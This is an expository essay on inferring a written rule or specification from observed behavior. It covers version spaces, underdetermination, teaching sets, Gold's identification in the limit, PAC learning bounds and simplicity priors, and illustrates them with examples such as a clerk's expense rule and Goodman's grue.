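# Inferring a Written Specification from Observed Behavior: Why Many Rules Fit and How to Tell Them Apart

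## How one set of examples fits several rules

Inferring a specification from behavior means watching a person, a program or an AI system act and writing down the rule it seems to follow. A specification states, in ordinary or formal language, what a system should do, or does, across all its inputs. Programmers infer one when they document old code that nobody remembers writing. Roboticists do it when a robot has to learn a chore from a human's demonstration, and AI researchers do it when they ask a language model to describe a task from a few examples. In each case, the record of behavior is finite, so many rules fit it, and those rules can give different answers on cases nobody has seen.

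*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022), a study of whether language models can write such task descriptions, gives a small example. Someone receives the sentence "The coffee is too hot" and answers "The, too, hot". The task could be to write all the words containing the letter T or all the three-letter words. A third rule, which picks out the first, fourth and fifth words, fits just as well. A second sentence and its answer can show which of the three rules is correct.

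| Rule | "The coffee is too hot" | "A cat ate two tiny green figs" |
|---|---|---|
| Words containing the letter T | The, too, hot | cat, ate, two, tiny |
| Three-letter words | The, too, hot | cat, ate, two |
| First, fourth and fifth words | The, too, hot | A, two, tiny |

The coffee sentence with its answer is a *demonstration*, one observed piece of behavior. The *intended rule* is the rule the demonstrator had in mind or was following, and a *candidate rule* is any rule that fits every demonstration so far. An observer considers only some of the conceivable rules, and this set is the *hypothesis class*. The candidate rules in it form the *version space*. If the class contains only the three rules in the table, the version space has three members after the coffee sentence and one after the answer "cat, ate, two". The sentence about the cat is a *distinguishing input*, an input on which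 two candidate rules give different outputs. "The soup is too hot" would not have narrowed the version space, because all three rules give "The, too, hot" again.

Some rules differ only in wording. Two rules are *behaviorally equivalent* when they give the same output on every input in the stated domain. "Words containing the letter T" and "words containing the twentieth letter of the alphabet" are equivalent on any English sentence, so confusing them does no harm. Equivalence depends on the domain. The rule "the first word and the last two words" also fits the coffee sentence, and it is equivalent to "the first, fourth and fifth words" as long as every input has five words. On the cat sentence it gives "A, green, figs". *Underdetermination* occurs when the evidence fits two or more rules that are not behaviorally equivalent. A rule is *identifiable* if it can be recovered from the given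 kind of evidence, exactly or up to a stated set of harmless differences.

For an agent that acts over time, a *policy* specifies the action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. A delivery robot's policy would list the turn it takes at every junction, including junctions where nobody has watched it. A *reward function* assigns numerical scores to states and actions to represent what the agent is trying to achieve. Different reward functions can lead to the same policy, so even a full record of the robot's turns may not be enough to identify its goal.

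### Counting the rules that fit

If the observer assumes nothing about the rule, we can count exactly how many rules fit the examples. Suppose there are N possible inputs and the output is always yes or no. A complete rule, however it is worded, then amounts to a table with N rows and a yes or a no in each, and there are 2^N such tables. Seeing n different cases fixes n rows. The other N − n rows can hold either answer, so 2^(N−n) tables still fit.

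Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. After 20 different inputs have been observed, 1,004 remain, and each could have either of two outputs, so 2^1004 input-output tables fit the observations. That number has 303 digits. Observing one more new input halves it to 2^1003.

Exactly half of the remaining tables have a yes in any given unseen row, as Mitchell explains in the textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*. Each of these tables has a counterpart that has a no in that row, is identical everywhere else, and fits the record equally well. The only way to narrow the tables to one is therefore to see all 1,024 inputs. Mitchell writes that a learner without prior assumptions "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

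Any ability to generalize must therefore come from somewhere other than the demonstrations, usually the hypothesis class. Mitchell's running example is a friend who enjoys a water sport on some days and not on others. Six weather attributes describe each day, which makes 96 possible days and 2^96 tables. If the observer considers only rules that join conditions with "and", such as "sunny and windy", there are 5,120 ways to write a rule, but only 973 of them differ in behavior. Four demonstrations cut the 973 to six, whereas 2^92 unrestricted tables would still fit the same four days. However, no "and" rule can express a preference for days that are sunny or cloudy. If the friend has that preference, three correct demonstrations can be enough to leave the version space empty.

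Nearly all of the 2^1004 rivals are implausible tables that match the record for twenty rows and then continue at random. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* (Worrall, 2011) argues that a rival scientific theory that fits the data so far is always available, but that fitting the data does not make it equally well supported. That seems right, and few people who saw the coffee sentence would bet on the rule about word positions. But the objection does not reduce the number of rules that fit the demonstrations, and the demonstrations cannot rank those rules. Anyone who prefers one is therefore relying on a *prior*, a weighting of rules held before seeing the demonstrations.

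Observers also tend to overlook serious rival rules. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles for which every hypothesis that fits can be listed. On puzzles with 125 or 160 valid answers, three leading language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) proposed only valid hypotheses, but they found just 58% to 79% of the set because they kept repeating earlier proposals.

### Four sources of ambiguity

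Collecting more demonstrations is the obvious remedy. Whether it works depends on where the ambiguity comes from.

The simplest reason several rules fit is that the record has too few cases. More data does solve this problem, provided the intended rule is among the hypotheses considered. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) measured how quickly in *Beyond Prediction*, using inputs with seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and hidden rules that used at most four of them. For rules joining up to three conditions with "and", the median number of rival rules that still fit was 1,013 after 5 demonstrations, 24 after 12 and zero after 30. For rules of the form "at least three of these four conditions hold", the corresponding numbers were 41,537, 660 and 4. When the researchers drew fresh sets of demonstrations for the same rules, between 72% and 96% of the variation in how many they needed came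 from which cases happened to turn up, and the rest from which rule was hidden. A few well-chosen cases can therefore be as informative as a long record of ordinary ones. In real data on yeast genes, Chen and colleagues likewise found that one experiment, which disabled a particular pair of genes, eliminated far more hypotheses than the others.

Sometimes the rules differ only on a kind of case that the record never includes. A million five-word sentences would not separate "the first, fourth and fifth words" from "the first word and the last two". One of the *HypoSpace* puzzles has the same structure. It shows a stack of blocks from above, so the picture records which columns contain blocks but not how high each column is. With three occupied columns and up to three layers, 27 arrangements produce the same picture. Looking from above again will never reduce that number, but a view from the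 side would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes choices that present evidence leaves open from choices that all possible evidence leaves open. More data can help only with the first kind of choice, and it may have to be a different kind of data, like the side view of the blocks. No data will separate two rules that agree on every case anyone could observe.

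A third source is the demonstrator, who may make mistakes or act on beliefs the observer does not know about. Suppose the person with the coffee sentence meant three-letter words, but carelessly added "tiny" to the cat sentence. An observer who trusts the record will discard the intended rule and settle on the letter T with complete confidence. Mitchell points out that any wrong label is certain to remove the true rule from the version space. Later demonstrations may eventually empty the version space, which at least shows the observer that something is wrong. But the version space also ends up empty when the demonstrations are perfect and the intended rule was never in the hypothesis class.

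If mistakes are rare and random, an observer who allows for them can outweigh them with more demonstrations. This does not work for systematic errors. For instance, people who show a robot how to do a task do not attend to every feature of it, and more demonstrations from the same person would mostly show the same inattention. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, treats the variation as a sign that the person was not attending to them, and has the robot ask about them.

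Hidden beliefs are worse, because they can produce perfectly consistent behavior. A commuter who takes the long way home every evening may enjoy the river or may believe that the bridge is closed, and another month of identical evenings would not tell an observer which. To predict an action from a goal, an observer needs assumptions about the agent's beliefs and about its *planner*, the process, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in science. He argued that hypotheses yield predictions only in groups, so a failed prediction shows that some hypothesis in the group is false without showing which one.

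The last source appears once the rule is written down, because two executors can interpret the same text differently. An *executor* is the person, model or procedure that turns a written rule into decisions. For example, "Write all the three-letter words" doesn't specify whether "it's" counts. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a classroom policy, "students cannot use AI for their homework", and a student who has an AI quiz her on the course material. The policy neither clearly prohibits this nor affirmatively allows it. In work on AI systems, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different executors using the same list of principles can label the same data differently, and concludes that such a list "is not a complete decision rule".

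Asking more readers about a text like this measures their disagreement more precisely but does not resolve it. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' disagreement over whether one sentence followed from another often persisted as researchers collected more judgments. Rewriting the text, attaching worked cases to it or naming the executor in advance works better. A formal language goes further, since its conclusions follow mechanically, but the writer must then spell out everything that a reader would otherwise supply. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the example "Sam is a dragon", which suggests that Sam is dangerous if the reader has English associations with dragons and that he brings good fortune if the reader has Chinese ones.

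### What the inferred rule is for

How much of this ambiguity an observer has to remove depends on what the rule is for. Predicting cases similar to the observed ones requires removing the least, because all the rules left in the version space may give the same answer on a new case long before only one rule remains. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 82.4% of test cases had only one possible answer before the demonstrations had singled out the rule. Across the experimental conditions, the median number of demonstrations needed ranged from 7 to 21 to determine the answer to a test case, and from 14 to 52 to determine the whole rule. The natural way to test a rule for this purpose is to check its answers on new cases from the same source.

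Such a check gives little evidence about cases unlike the ones tested. A rule about the first, fourth and fifth words can score perfectly on five-word sentences and then fail on every longer one. A difference between the kinds of cases observed or tested and the kinds met later is called *distribution shift*. To predict behavior in the new cases, an observer needs demonstrations of those kinds or a reason to think that the assumptions behind the hypothesis class still hold. For agents, one attractive reason is that a goal or a belief should carry over from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can predict on this basis. It assumes that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behavior, and derives bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has seen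 it act, which set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavior alone.

Good predictions are weak evidence that a model has recovered the intended rule. Liu and colleagues gave four older open-weight models 100 or 200 demonstrations, enough to single out the rule in all but one instance. The models predicted 67% to 83% of new cases correctly, but the rules they wrote down were right on only 50% to 63% of those cases, where guessing would score 50%. *MIRAGE* (2024) had earlier found the same gap between handling new examples and stating the rule. Liu and colleagues also found the reverse gap. When they trained a small model only to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks together raised both scores to 97% or more.

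Even with a perfect record of behavior, we cannot tell apart rules that always produce the same behavior. The record also shows what the demonstrator did, including the stray "tiny", so evidence of what they meant has to come from elsewhere, such as the purpose of the task or their own account of it. For the coffee sentence, it makes sense to ask the demonstrator, though someone will have to interpret the reply too.

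## When examples can single out one rule

Sometimes a few examples leave exactly one rule in the version space. Suppose a clerk approves or rejects expense claims, and an observer notes whether each claim has a receipt, has a manager's signature, is for travel, and is under $100. There are 16 possible kinds of claim. The observer considers only "and" rules, such as "it has a receipt and it is not for travel". For each attribute, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3^4 = 81 rules. This count excludes the rule that rejects everything, which the first approval would eliminate. The clerk approves a claim if it has both a receipt and a signature.

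| Claim | Receipt | Signature | Travel | Under $100 | Decision | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | approve | 16 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | approve | 4 |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes | reject | 2 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | reject | 1 |

Claim 1 was approved, so a rule that fits must, for each of the four attributes, either ignore it or require the value claim 1 had. This leaves 2^4 = 16 rules. Claim 2 was also approved but differs in travel and amount, so the rule must ignore both. Four rules are left: approve everything, require a receipt, require a signature, or require both. Claim 3 is claim 1 without the receipt, and its rejection eliminates "approve everything" and "require a signature". Claim 4 is claim 1 without the signature, and its rejection eliminates "require a receipt", leaving only the rule that requires both.

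Identifying the rule takes both approved and rejected claims. Any claim with a receipt and a signature also satisfies the three looser rules, so an observer who saw only approvals, even all four kinds, would still have four candidate rules. An observer who saw only rejections, even all twelve kinds, would still have nine of the 81 rules, because a rule with an extra condition, such as "and it is for travel", would reject those claims too.

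Claims 3 and 4 are useful because each lacks only one thing the clerk requires. If the clerk had instead rejected a claim with neither a receipt nor a signature, the observer would have learned only that at least one of them matters, and three rules would still have fit.

### Teaching sets

The four claims form a *teaching set*, a set of labeled examples that only one rule in the class fits. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the *teaching dimension* of a class as the number of examples a helpful teacher needs for the hardest rule in it, which is the rule whose smallest teaching set is largest. The examples must work for every learner that considers only rules that fit them. Without this condition, teacher and learner could agree on a code in which showing claim 7 means "rule 7", regardless of what the clerk decided about that claim.

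Singling out an "and" rule that uses r of n attributes takes min(r + 2, n + 1) examples. Two approvals that differ on every attribute the rule doesn't use show that those attributes are irrelevant, and each required attribute then needs its own rejection. With fewer than r rejections, a looser rule always fits the examples too. To build one, pick one requirement that each rejected claim failed. A rule with only those requirements rejects the same claims. A rule that uses all n attributes has no irrelevant ones, so it needs only one approval. The clerk's rule needs four examples, and the teaching dimension of the whole class is five. With ten attributes there are 3^10 = 59,049 "and" rules, but a teacher never needs more than 11 examples.

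Near misses also matter for numerical limits. Suppose a bank lends to applicants aged 30 to 40 with incomes of $20,000 to $50,000, counted in whole years and whole thousands. Six examples identify this rule among all rules that set one range for each quantity. Two are acceptable applicants, one at both lower limits (aged 30 with $20,000) and one at both upper limits (aged 40 with $50,000). The other four each fall just outside one limit, such as an applicant aged 29 with $20,000. Goldman and Kearns show that identifying a rule with d ranges requires 2 + 2d examples.

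Rules with "or" can take many more examples to single out. Suppose the clerk approves claims with "a receipt and a signature, or a pre-approval", and the observer considers only rules that combine required items with "and" and "or". Four examples are enough. The clerk approves a claim with only a receipt and a signature, and one with only a pre-approval. The clerk rejects a claim that has everything except a receipt and a pre-approval, and one that has everything except a signature and a pre-approval. Any third alternative that let in new claims would also let in one of the two rejected claims. But if a rule has ten alternatives, each requiring two things that no other alternative mentions, ruling out an eleventh takes 2^10 = 1,024 rejections. An observer who already knows that there are only ten needs at most 30 examples, by a bound that Goldman and Kearns prove.

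Some classes of rules look simple but are very hard to teach. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the class contains one rule that accepts everything and 1,024 rules that each reject a different input. To teach "accept everything", a teacher must show all 1,024 inputs, because each example rules out only the rule that rejects that input. If "accept everything" is removed from the class, any remaining rule can be taught with one example, the input it rejects. So whether a short record can identify a rule may depend on whether the observer thinks there might be no exception.

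Finding the smallest teaching set is also computationally hard in general. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to set cover, where each example "covers" the rival rules it eliminates and the aim is to cover them all with as few examples as possible. Because a teacher knows the intended rule, they can repeatedly choose the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals, which gives a set within a logarithmic factor of the minimum size. An observer who must pick cases and ask for their labels needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension, and may need far more.

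### Rules with infinitely many cases

With 16 kinds of claim, an observer could in principle see them all, but rules about sentences or numbers often apply to infinitely many inputs. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proposed a definition of success for such rules, called *identification in the limit*. Gold was interested in how people learn languages, and his theory treats a language as a set of strings, so identifying a language means identifying the rule for which strings belong to it. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a learner that receives an endless sequence of examples and makes a guess after each one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It has to do this for every rule in the class and for every order of the examples.

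Whether examples can single out one rule depends heavily on whether the learner sees only positive examples, which are inputs the rule accepts, or sees every input with a label. For example, an observer might see only the whole numbers that a machine accepts. If the observer knows that the machine accepts a finite list, the observer can simply guess exactly the numbers seen so far. The guess becomes correct once every number on the list has appeared, and it stays correct after that.

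Gold proved that no learner can identify the class from positive examples if we add the rule "accept every whole number". Suppose a learner succeeds on all the finite lists, and we show it the number 1 over and over. This is a complete record of the rule "only 1", so the learner must eventually guess that rule. We then add 2, and repeat 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "only 1 and 2". Then we add 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so the sequence is a valid record of "accept every whole number", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that rule.

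Suppose the learner instead switches to "every whole number" at some point and keeps that guess. It has seen only finitely many numbers by then. If the machine accepts exactly those numbers, no later example will contradict the guess, and the learner will remain wrong.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The theorem covers every possible learner, whatever its memory, strategy or biases, so it still applies to a learner that prefers simpler rules. It is about classes of rules, since a learner can trivially learn any single rule by always guessing it. Even an infinite class is learnable if no two of its rules have an example in common, because the first example then identifies the rule.

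A guess that is too broad fits every positive example of the intended rule, so positive examples can never rule it out. This is also why approvals could not identify the clerk's rule. The problem affects many useful classes of languages, because they contain all the finite languages and some infinite ones. Lange and colleagues mention the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a simple search pattern can describe, and the context-free languages, which include most of the syntax of programming languages.

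Labels remove this obstacle. If every input eventually appears with its correct label, a learner can come to settle on the right rule from any class whose rules can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. Gold proved this too, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the result. The learner guesses the first rule on the list that fits every example so far. Only finitely many wrong rules come before the right one, and some example eventually refutes each of those. All the rules anyone could write in words or code would fit in such a list. But the result puts no limit on how long the learner may take, and in this form it also allows learners that no computer could run.

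Li and colleagues study a weaker kind of record, in which the learner sees two inputs and knows only that the rule treats them differently. For example, an auditor might know that the clerk approved one of two claims without knowing which. A rule and its exact opposite produce the same pairs, so the learner can't tell them apart if both are in the class. With error-free data, a learner can identify strictly fewer classes of rules from such pairs than from positive examples. However, pairs can be more robust to errors. Suppose each rule in a class accepts every input except one. If one positive example may be wrong, a list of all the inputs is a possible record of every rule in the class, so no learner can succeed. But every correct pair contains the exceptional input, so a learner given pairs can identify it despite any finite number of bad ones.

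### Being right without knowing it

A learner can settle on the right rule without being able to tell that it has. Someone who has seen the machine accept 1, 2 and 3 a thousand times each, and guesses "only 1, 2 and 3", may well be right, but the next number could be 4. Lange and colleagues note that whether a learner has reached its final guess is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can always tell. The clerk's observer could be certain, because only one of the 81 rules was left after claim 4. Such certainty requires a finite set of cases that rules out every rival. No set of accepted numbers does that for "only 1, 2 and 3", because a longer list always fits too.

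*Generation in the limit* is an easier task than naming the rule, because the learner only has to produce new inputs that the rule accepts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can eventually do this from positive examples for any class of rules that can be put in a numbered list, as long as each rule accepts infinitely many inputs. This includes classes for which identification is impossible, so a system may eventually produce only correct outputs without ever settling on the rule.

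Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, also require the learner to eventually certify its output. It may do so only if the output is valid under every rule that still fits the examples. They prove that this is strictly harder than settling on a fixed set of valid outputs, which is strictly harder than producing only valid outputs from some point on.

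### When positive examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identifying a class of rules from positive examples. Every rule in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its own examples that no narrower rule in the class also covers. After seeing the tell-tale, the learner can safely guess the rule, because the intended rule cannot be a narrower one, and if it is any other rule, an example that the guess excludes will eventually appear. "Accept every whole number" has no tell-tale when the class contains all the finite lists, because any finite set of numbers is itself one of those lists. A learner that runs on a computer also needs a procedure for listing the members of each tell-tale, but Lange and colleagues explain that it does not need to know when the list is complete.

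Mansouri and colleagues credit later work with an equivalent form of the condition. Each rule has a finite set of examples that fit it, chosen so that for any two rules, at least one of the two sets contains an example the other rule rejects. Otherwise, both sets would fit both rules, and a learner that had seen all of those examples would have no basis for choosing between the rules.

Another of Angluin's conditions, *finite thickness*, is often easier to check. A class has finite thickness if each string belongs to only finitely many of its languages. This is sufficient for identifying the class from positive examples but not necessary, since the finite lists are learnable even though every number belongs to infinitely many of them.

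Lange and colleagues show that a small change to a class of rules can determine whether it is learnable. The rules are patterns built from letters and repeatable parts, such as "an a, then some b's, then an a". If a repeatable part must appear at least once, no pattern contains more letters than the strings it produces, so each string fits only finitely many different rules and the class is learnable. If a repeatable part can also be absent, an example gives no sign of the parts missing from it, and the class is not learnable when the alphabet has at least two letters.

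Researchers have also studied easier versions of the problem. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner give a list of k guesses and extends Angluin's condition to this case. For any k, some classes can be identified with k + 1 guesses but not with k. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues in which the learner also sees traces of the computation that accepted each string. With those traces, the learner can identify languages across the Chomsky hierarchy (the standard ranking of languages by complexity), including classes that Gold's theorem rules out for positive examples alone.

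When labels are available, an observer can also rely on a *characteristic sample*, a finite set of labeled examples from which a particular algorithm recovers the rule, even when given more correctly labeled examples. Suppose the intended rule accepts strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of b's. A standard algorithm can recover it from five labeled strings. The rule accepts the empty string, "a" and "bb", and rejects "b" and "ba". The algorithm gives each string its own state, then merges states wherever the labels allow, ending with one state for an even number of b's and one for an odd number.

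These five strings are not a teaching set when all rules about a's and b's are allowed, because many other rules fit them too. For example, "reject only strings with exactly one b" gives the same five answers but accepts "bbb", which the intended rule rejects. That rule needs three states, and the algorithm does not find it because the algorithm merges states whenever it can. The algorithm therefore relies partly on its preference for small machines to identify the intended rule. Every rule that a finite-state machine can carry out has a characteristic sample of manageable size, but an observer who does not already know the rule generally cannot tell whether the record contains such a sample.

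### Building demonstrations that identify a rule

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning to make sure that the puzzles in their benchmark, HERO'S JOURNEY, have an answer. The benchmark tests whether language models can infer a rule from demonstrations, which are accounts of past adventures, and then act on it. In four of its eight tasks, the model must choose an item, such as the weapon that will defeat a guardian. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger or merchant, and a role, such as prophet or berserker, and a hidden rule links these traits to the item. For each kind of rule, the researchers worked out what the demonstrations must contain.

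In the additive task, the weapon's size is the sum of a number for class and a number for role. A ranger contributes 2 and a merchant 1, while a prophet contributes 2 and a berserker 1. Suppose the demonstrations show only that a ranger-prophet needs size 4 and a merchant-berserker needs size 2. Then a ranger-berserker might need size 1 or size 4, depending on how each sum is split between class and role. If another demonstration shows that a merchant-prophet needs size 3, the ranger-berserker must need size 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

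The general condition is that the demonstrations connect all the traits. If a line joins each class and role that a demonstration pairs, every trait must be reachable from every other along these lines. With three classes and three roles, five well-placed pairs are enough. The benchmark shows six of the nine pairs and tests the model on the other three. Even then, if contributions could be negative, an observer could add 1 to every class's contribution and subtract 1 from every role's without changing any sum. The two versions would be behaviorally equivalent, so the difference is harmless.

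In the override task, a guardian's class determines the weapon, unless the guardian is a chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon), in which case only a "great" weapon works. The demonstrations must show every class with at least one ordinary role, because otherwise that class's usual weapon would be unknown. They must also show chirurgeons of at least two classes. If the only chirurgeon in the record were a ranger, "chirurgeons always need a great weapon" and "rangers always need a great weapon" would both explain that case. The test then asks about a chirurgeon from a class that the demonstrations have paired only with ordinary roles.

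These conditions identify the rule only within its own family. A lookup table with a separate entry for each pair of traits also fits the demonstrations, and it could give any answer for pairs the demonstrations leave out. The models also aren't told which family the rule comes from, and the prompt includes four accounts that follow no pattern. Zheng and colleagues carefully describe the target rule as "at least a recoverable explanation".

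The researchers also varied how many demonstrations they gave two models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. On four of the eight tasks, scores rose until the models had all the demonstrations needed to identify the rule, then leveled off, even with twice that many. This is some evidence that the two models were using the information that identifies the rule, although models often fail when the demonstrations are sufficient too.

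### Rules that are probably almost right

Usually nobody selects the cases so carefully, and the observer has to work with whatever comes in. A weaker goal is then more realistic: a rule that is probably almost right. This is the idea behind *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A rule's *error* is the chance that it gives the wrong answer on a random case from a given source. Suppose an observer chooses a finite class H of rules, then collects m independent random cases and finds a rule in H that fits all of them. The probability that such a rule has an error above e is at most d if

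m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e,

where |H| is the number of rules in the class.

A rule with an error above e has a chance of less than 1 − e of fitting one random case, and less than (1 − e)^m of fitting all m. Since (1 − e)^m is at most exp(−em) and the class contains at most |H| such rules, the probability that any of them fits all the cases is at most |H| × exp(−em). Requiring this bound to be at most d and solving for m gives the formula.

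For the 59,049 "and" rules over ten attributes, with e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives (10.99 + 3.00) / 0.01, or 1,399 cases. A teacher would need at most 11 cases to identify the rule exactly. The bound exceeds the 1,024 possible inputs because random cases repeat, and because it has to hold even for sources in which some inputs almost never appear.

The required number of cases grows slowly with the size of the class. With 20 attributes there are about 3.5 billion "and" rules, and 2,497 cases are enough. But if the observer allows every yes-or-no rule over ten attributes, |H| is 2^1024 and the bound rises to 71,278 cases. Most of those would be repeats, which fits the earlier result that a learner without assumptions has to see every input.

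Testing one rule takes fewer cases, provided someone wrote it down before seeing the test cases. Then |H| is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives 300 cases. If the rule gets all 300 random cases right, the observer can be 95% confident that its error is at most about 1%. A rule with an error of exactly 1% would pass with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Allowing one mistake raises the requirement to 473 cases.

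The 300 cases have to be new. If an observer searched through 59,049 rules that each had an error of 1%, about 2,900 of them would, on average, pass the same 300 tests by luck. A sensible procedure is therefore to infer the rule from one set of cases and test it on another.

Finding a rule that is almost right can take far fewer examples than identifying the exact rule. In the class described earlier, one rule accepts all 1,024 inputs and each of the others rejects one. Exact teaching could take all 1,024 inputs, but 300 random cases are probably enough to get within 1% error, whatever distribution the source draws them from. The observer guesses "accept everything" until a rejected input appears. If the rejected input makes up more than 1% of cases, it will probably appear among the 300, and if it is rarer, "accept everything" is wrong less than 1% of the time.

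An approximately correct rule may not be good enough when the exception is what matters. Suppose a clerk requires both a receipt and a signature, but only one expense claim in 200 has a receipt and no signature, and an observer concludes that the clerk requires only a receipt. This rule is right 99.5% of the time. It has a 22% chance of passing 300 random tests without a mistake, and the guarantee allows an error of 0.5% anyway. But the observer has missed the signature requirement, and anyone who follows the inferred rule will approve every unsigned claim that has a receipt.

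The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the observer may not be able to check. PAC learning in this form assumes that H contains the right rule. If it doesn't, there may be no rule in H that fits all the cases, and then the formula doesn't apply. If a rule in H does fit, the bound on its error still holds, but that rule cannot be the intended one. The observer must also choose H before looking at the cases, because adding rules until one fits makes the class larger than the size used in the formula.

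Finally, later cases must come from the same source as the tested ones. Three hundred correct answers on claims from one office give no such guarantee for claims from another, where unsigned receipts might be common.

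## How simplicity and assumptions about the demonstrator choose among rules

When a record is too short to single out one rule, an observer can still rank the rules that fit it. Bayes' rule gives the method. A rule's weight after the demonstrations, its *posterior*, is proportional to

prior of the rule × probability of the demonstrations if that rule is the intended one.

If somebody else picked the coffee sentence and the demonstrator only supplied the answer, "The, too, hot", that answer was certain under each of the three candidate rules, so the second factor is 1 for all three. It is 0 for every rule that gives a different answer. The demonstration therefore removes the rules that don't fit and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged. If the observer began with weights of 0.06 for three-letter words, 0.03 for the letter T and 0.01 for word positions, and the coffee sentence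 eliminates every other rule, the posteriors are 60%, 30% and 10%.

A common way to set the prior is by *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the rule down in some fixed language. A rule that takes L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, and it can keep the 2^1004 lookup tables that fit 20 observations in the earlier ten-attribute example from outweighing a short rule. Suppose a table takes 1,025 bits, one to mark it as a table and one for each of its 1,024 rows. All the tables that fit then have a combined weight of 2^1004 × 2^−1025, or 2^−21. A single 12-bit rule that fits has 512 times as much weight as all those tables combined.

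But this does not explain why a shorter rule should be more likely to be the intended one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that description lengths correspond formally to probability distributions. A rule is simple only relative to a way of describing rules, just as it is probable only relative to a prior. The formula 2^−L expresses a prior, which still needs to be justified.

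Bayesian prediction does guarantee a limit on mistakes, but the guarantee doesn't require a preference for short rules. Suppose an observer predicts each yes-or-no answer by a weighted vote of the rules that still fit. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so if the intended rule started with weight w, the observer makes at most log2(1/w) mistakes. For a 12-bit rule that is 12. The same bound holds for any prior that gives the intended rule weight w, including one that favors long rules. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts using all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. The proof that it eventually predicts well relies on its giving some weight to every computable pattern, and he finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds. The bound on mistakes also doesn't limit when they occur, so one could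 come after a thousand correct predictions.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman constructed a case in which that could happen. Suppose a gemologist has examined 1,000 emeralds before a future time t, and all of them were green. She concludes that all emeralds are green. Goodman defines an object as *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald she has examined is therefore also grue. If each instance of a generalization supports it, her observations support "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green". Yet the first emerald she examines after t should be green under one rule and blue under the other.

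The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a time, and Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that only words whose definitions don't refer to particular times or places are suitable for such inferences. Goodman adds the word *bleen*, for things that are blue if someone examines them before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" and "blue" by mentioning a time.

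| Word | Meaning for things examined before t | Meaning for all other things |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so their grammar and logic give no reason to choose one over the other. Whether a rule counts as simple depends on which vocabulary we choose.

Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. A word is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, to generalize from past cases. When two conflicting hypotheses have the same record of success, Goodman prefers the one with the better entrenched words. He prefers "green" to "grue" because people have made many predictions using "green" and almost none using "grue". A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older word it derives from. If neither hypothesis has the better entrenched words,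 the method doesn't choose between them.

Entrenchment is unsatisfying as an account of emeralds, since their color doesn't depend on anyone's linguistic habits. It is much more convincing when the observer is trying to infer another person's rule, because people make rules out of concepts they already use, so entrenchment is evidence about the demonstrator. If someone has sorted stones into two boxes, and every stone in the first box is green, their rule was almost certainly about green.

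David Lewis and others instead looked for the difference between green and grue in the world. On Lewis's view, some properties are *natural*, roughly meaning they mark real similarities between things, and green is more natural than grue. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* suggests reading him as holding that, unless people have evidence to the contrary, they can rationally generalize about natural properties without first having evidence that those properties carry over to new cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, skeptics think that calling some properties more natural than others mistakes human concerns and purposes for a feature of the world.

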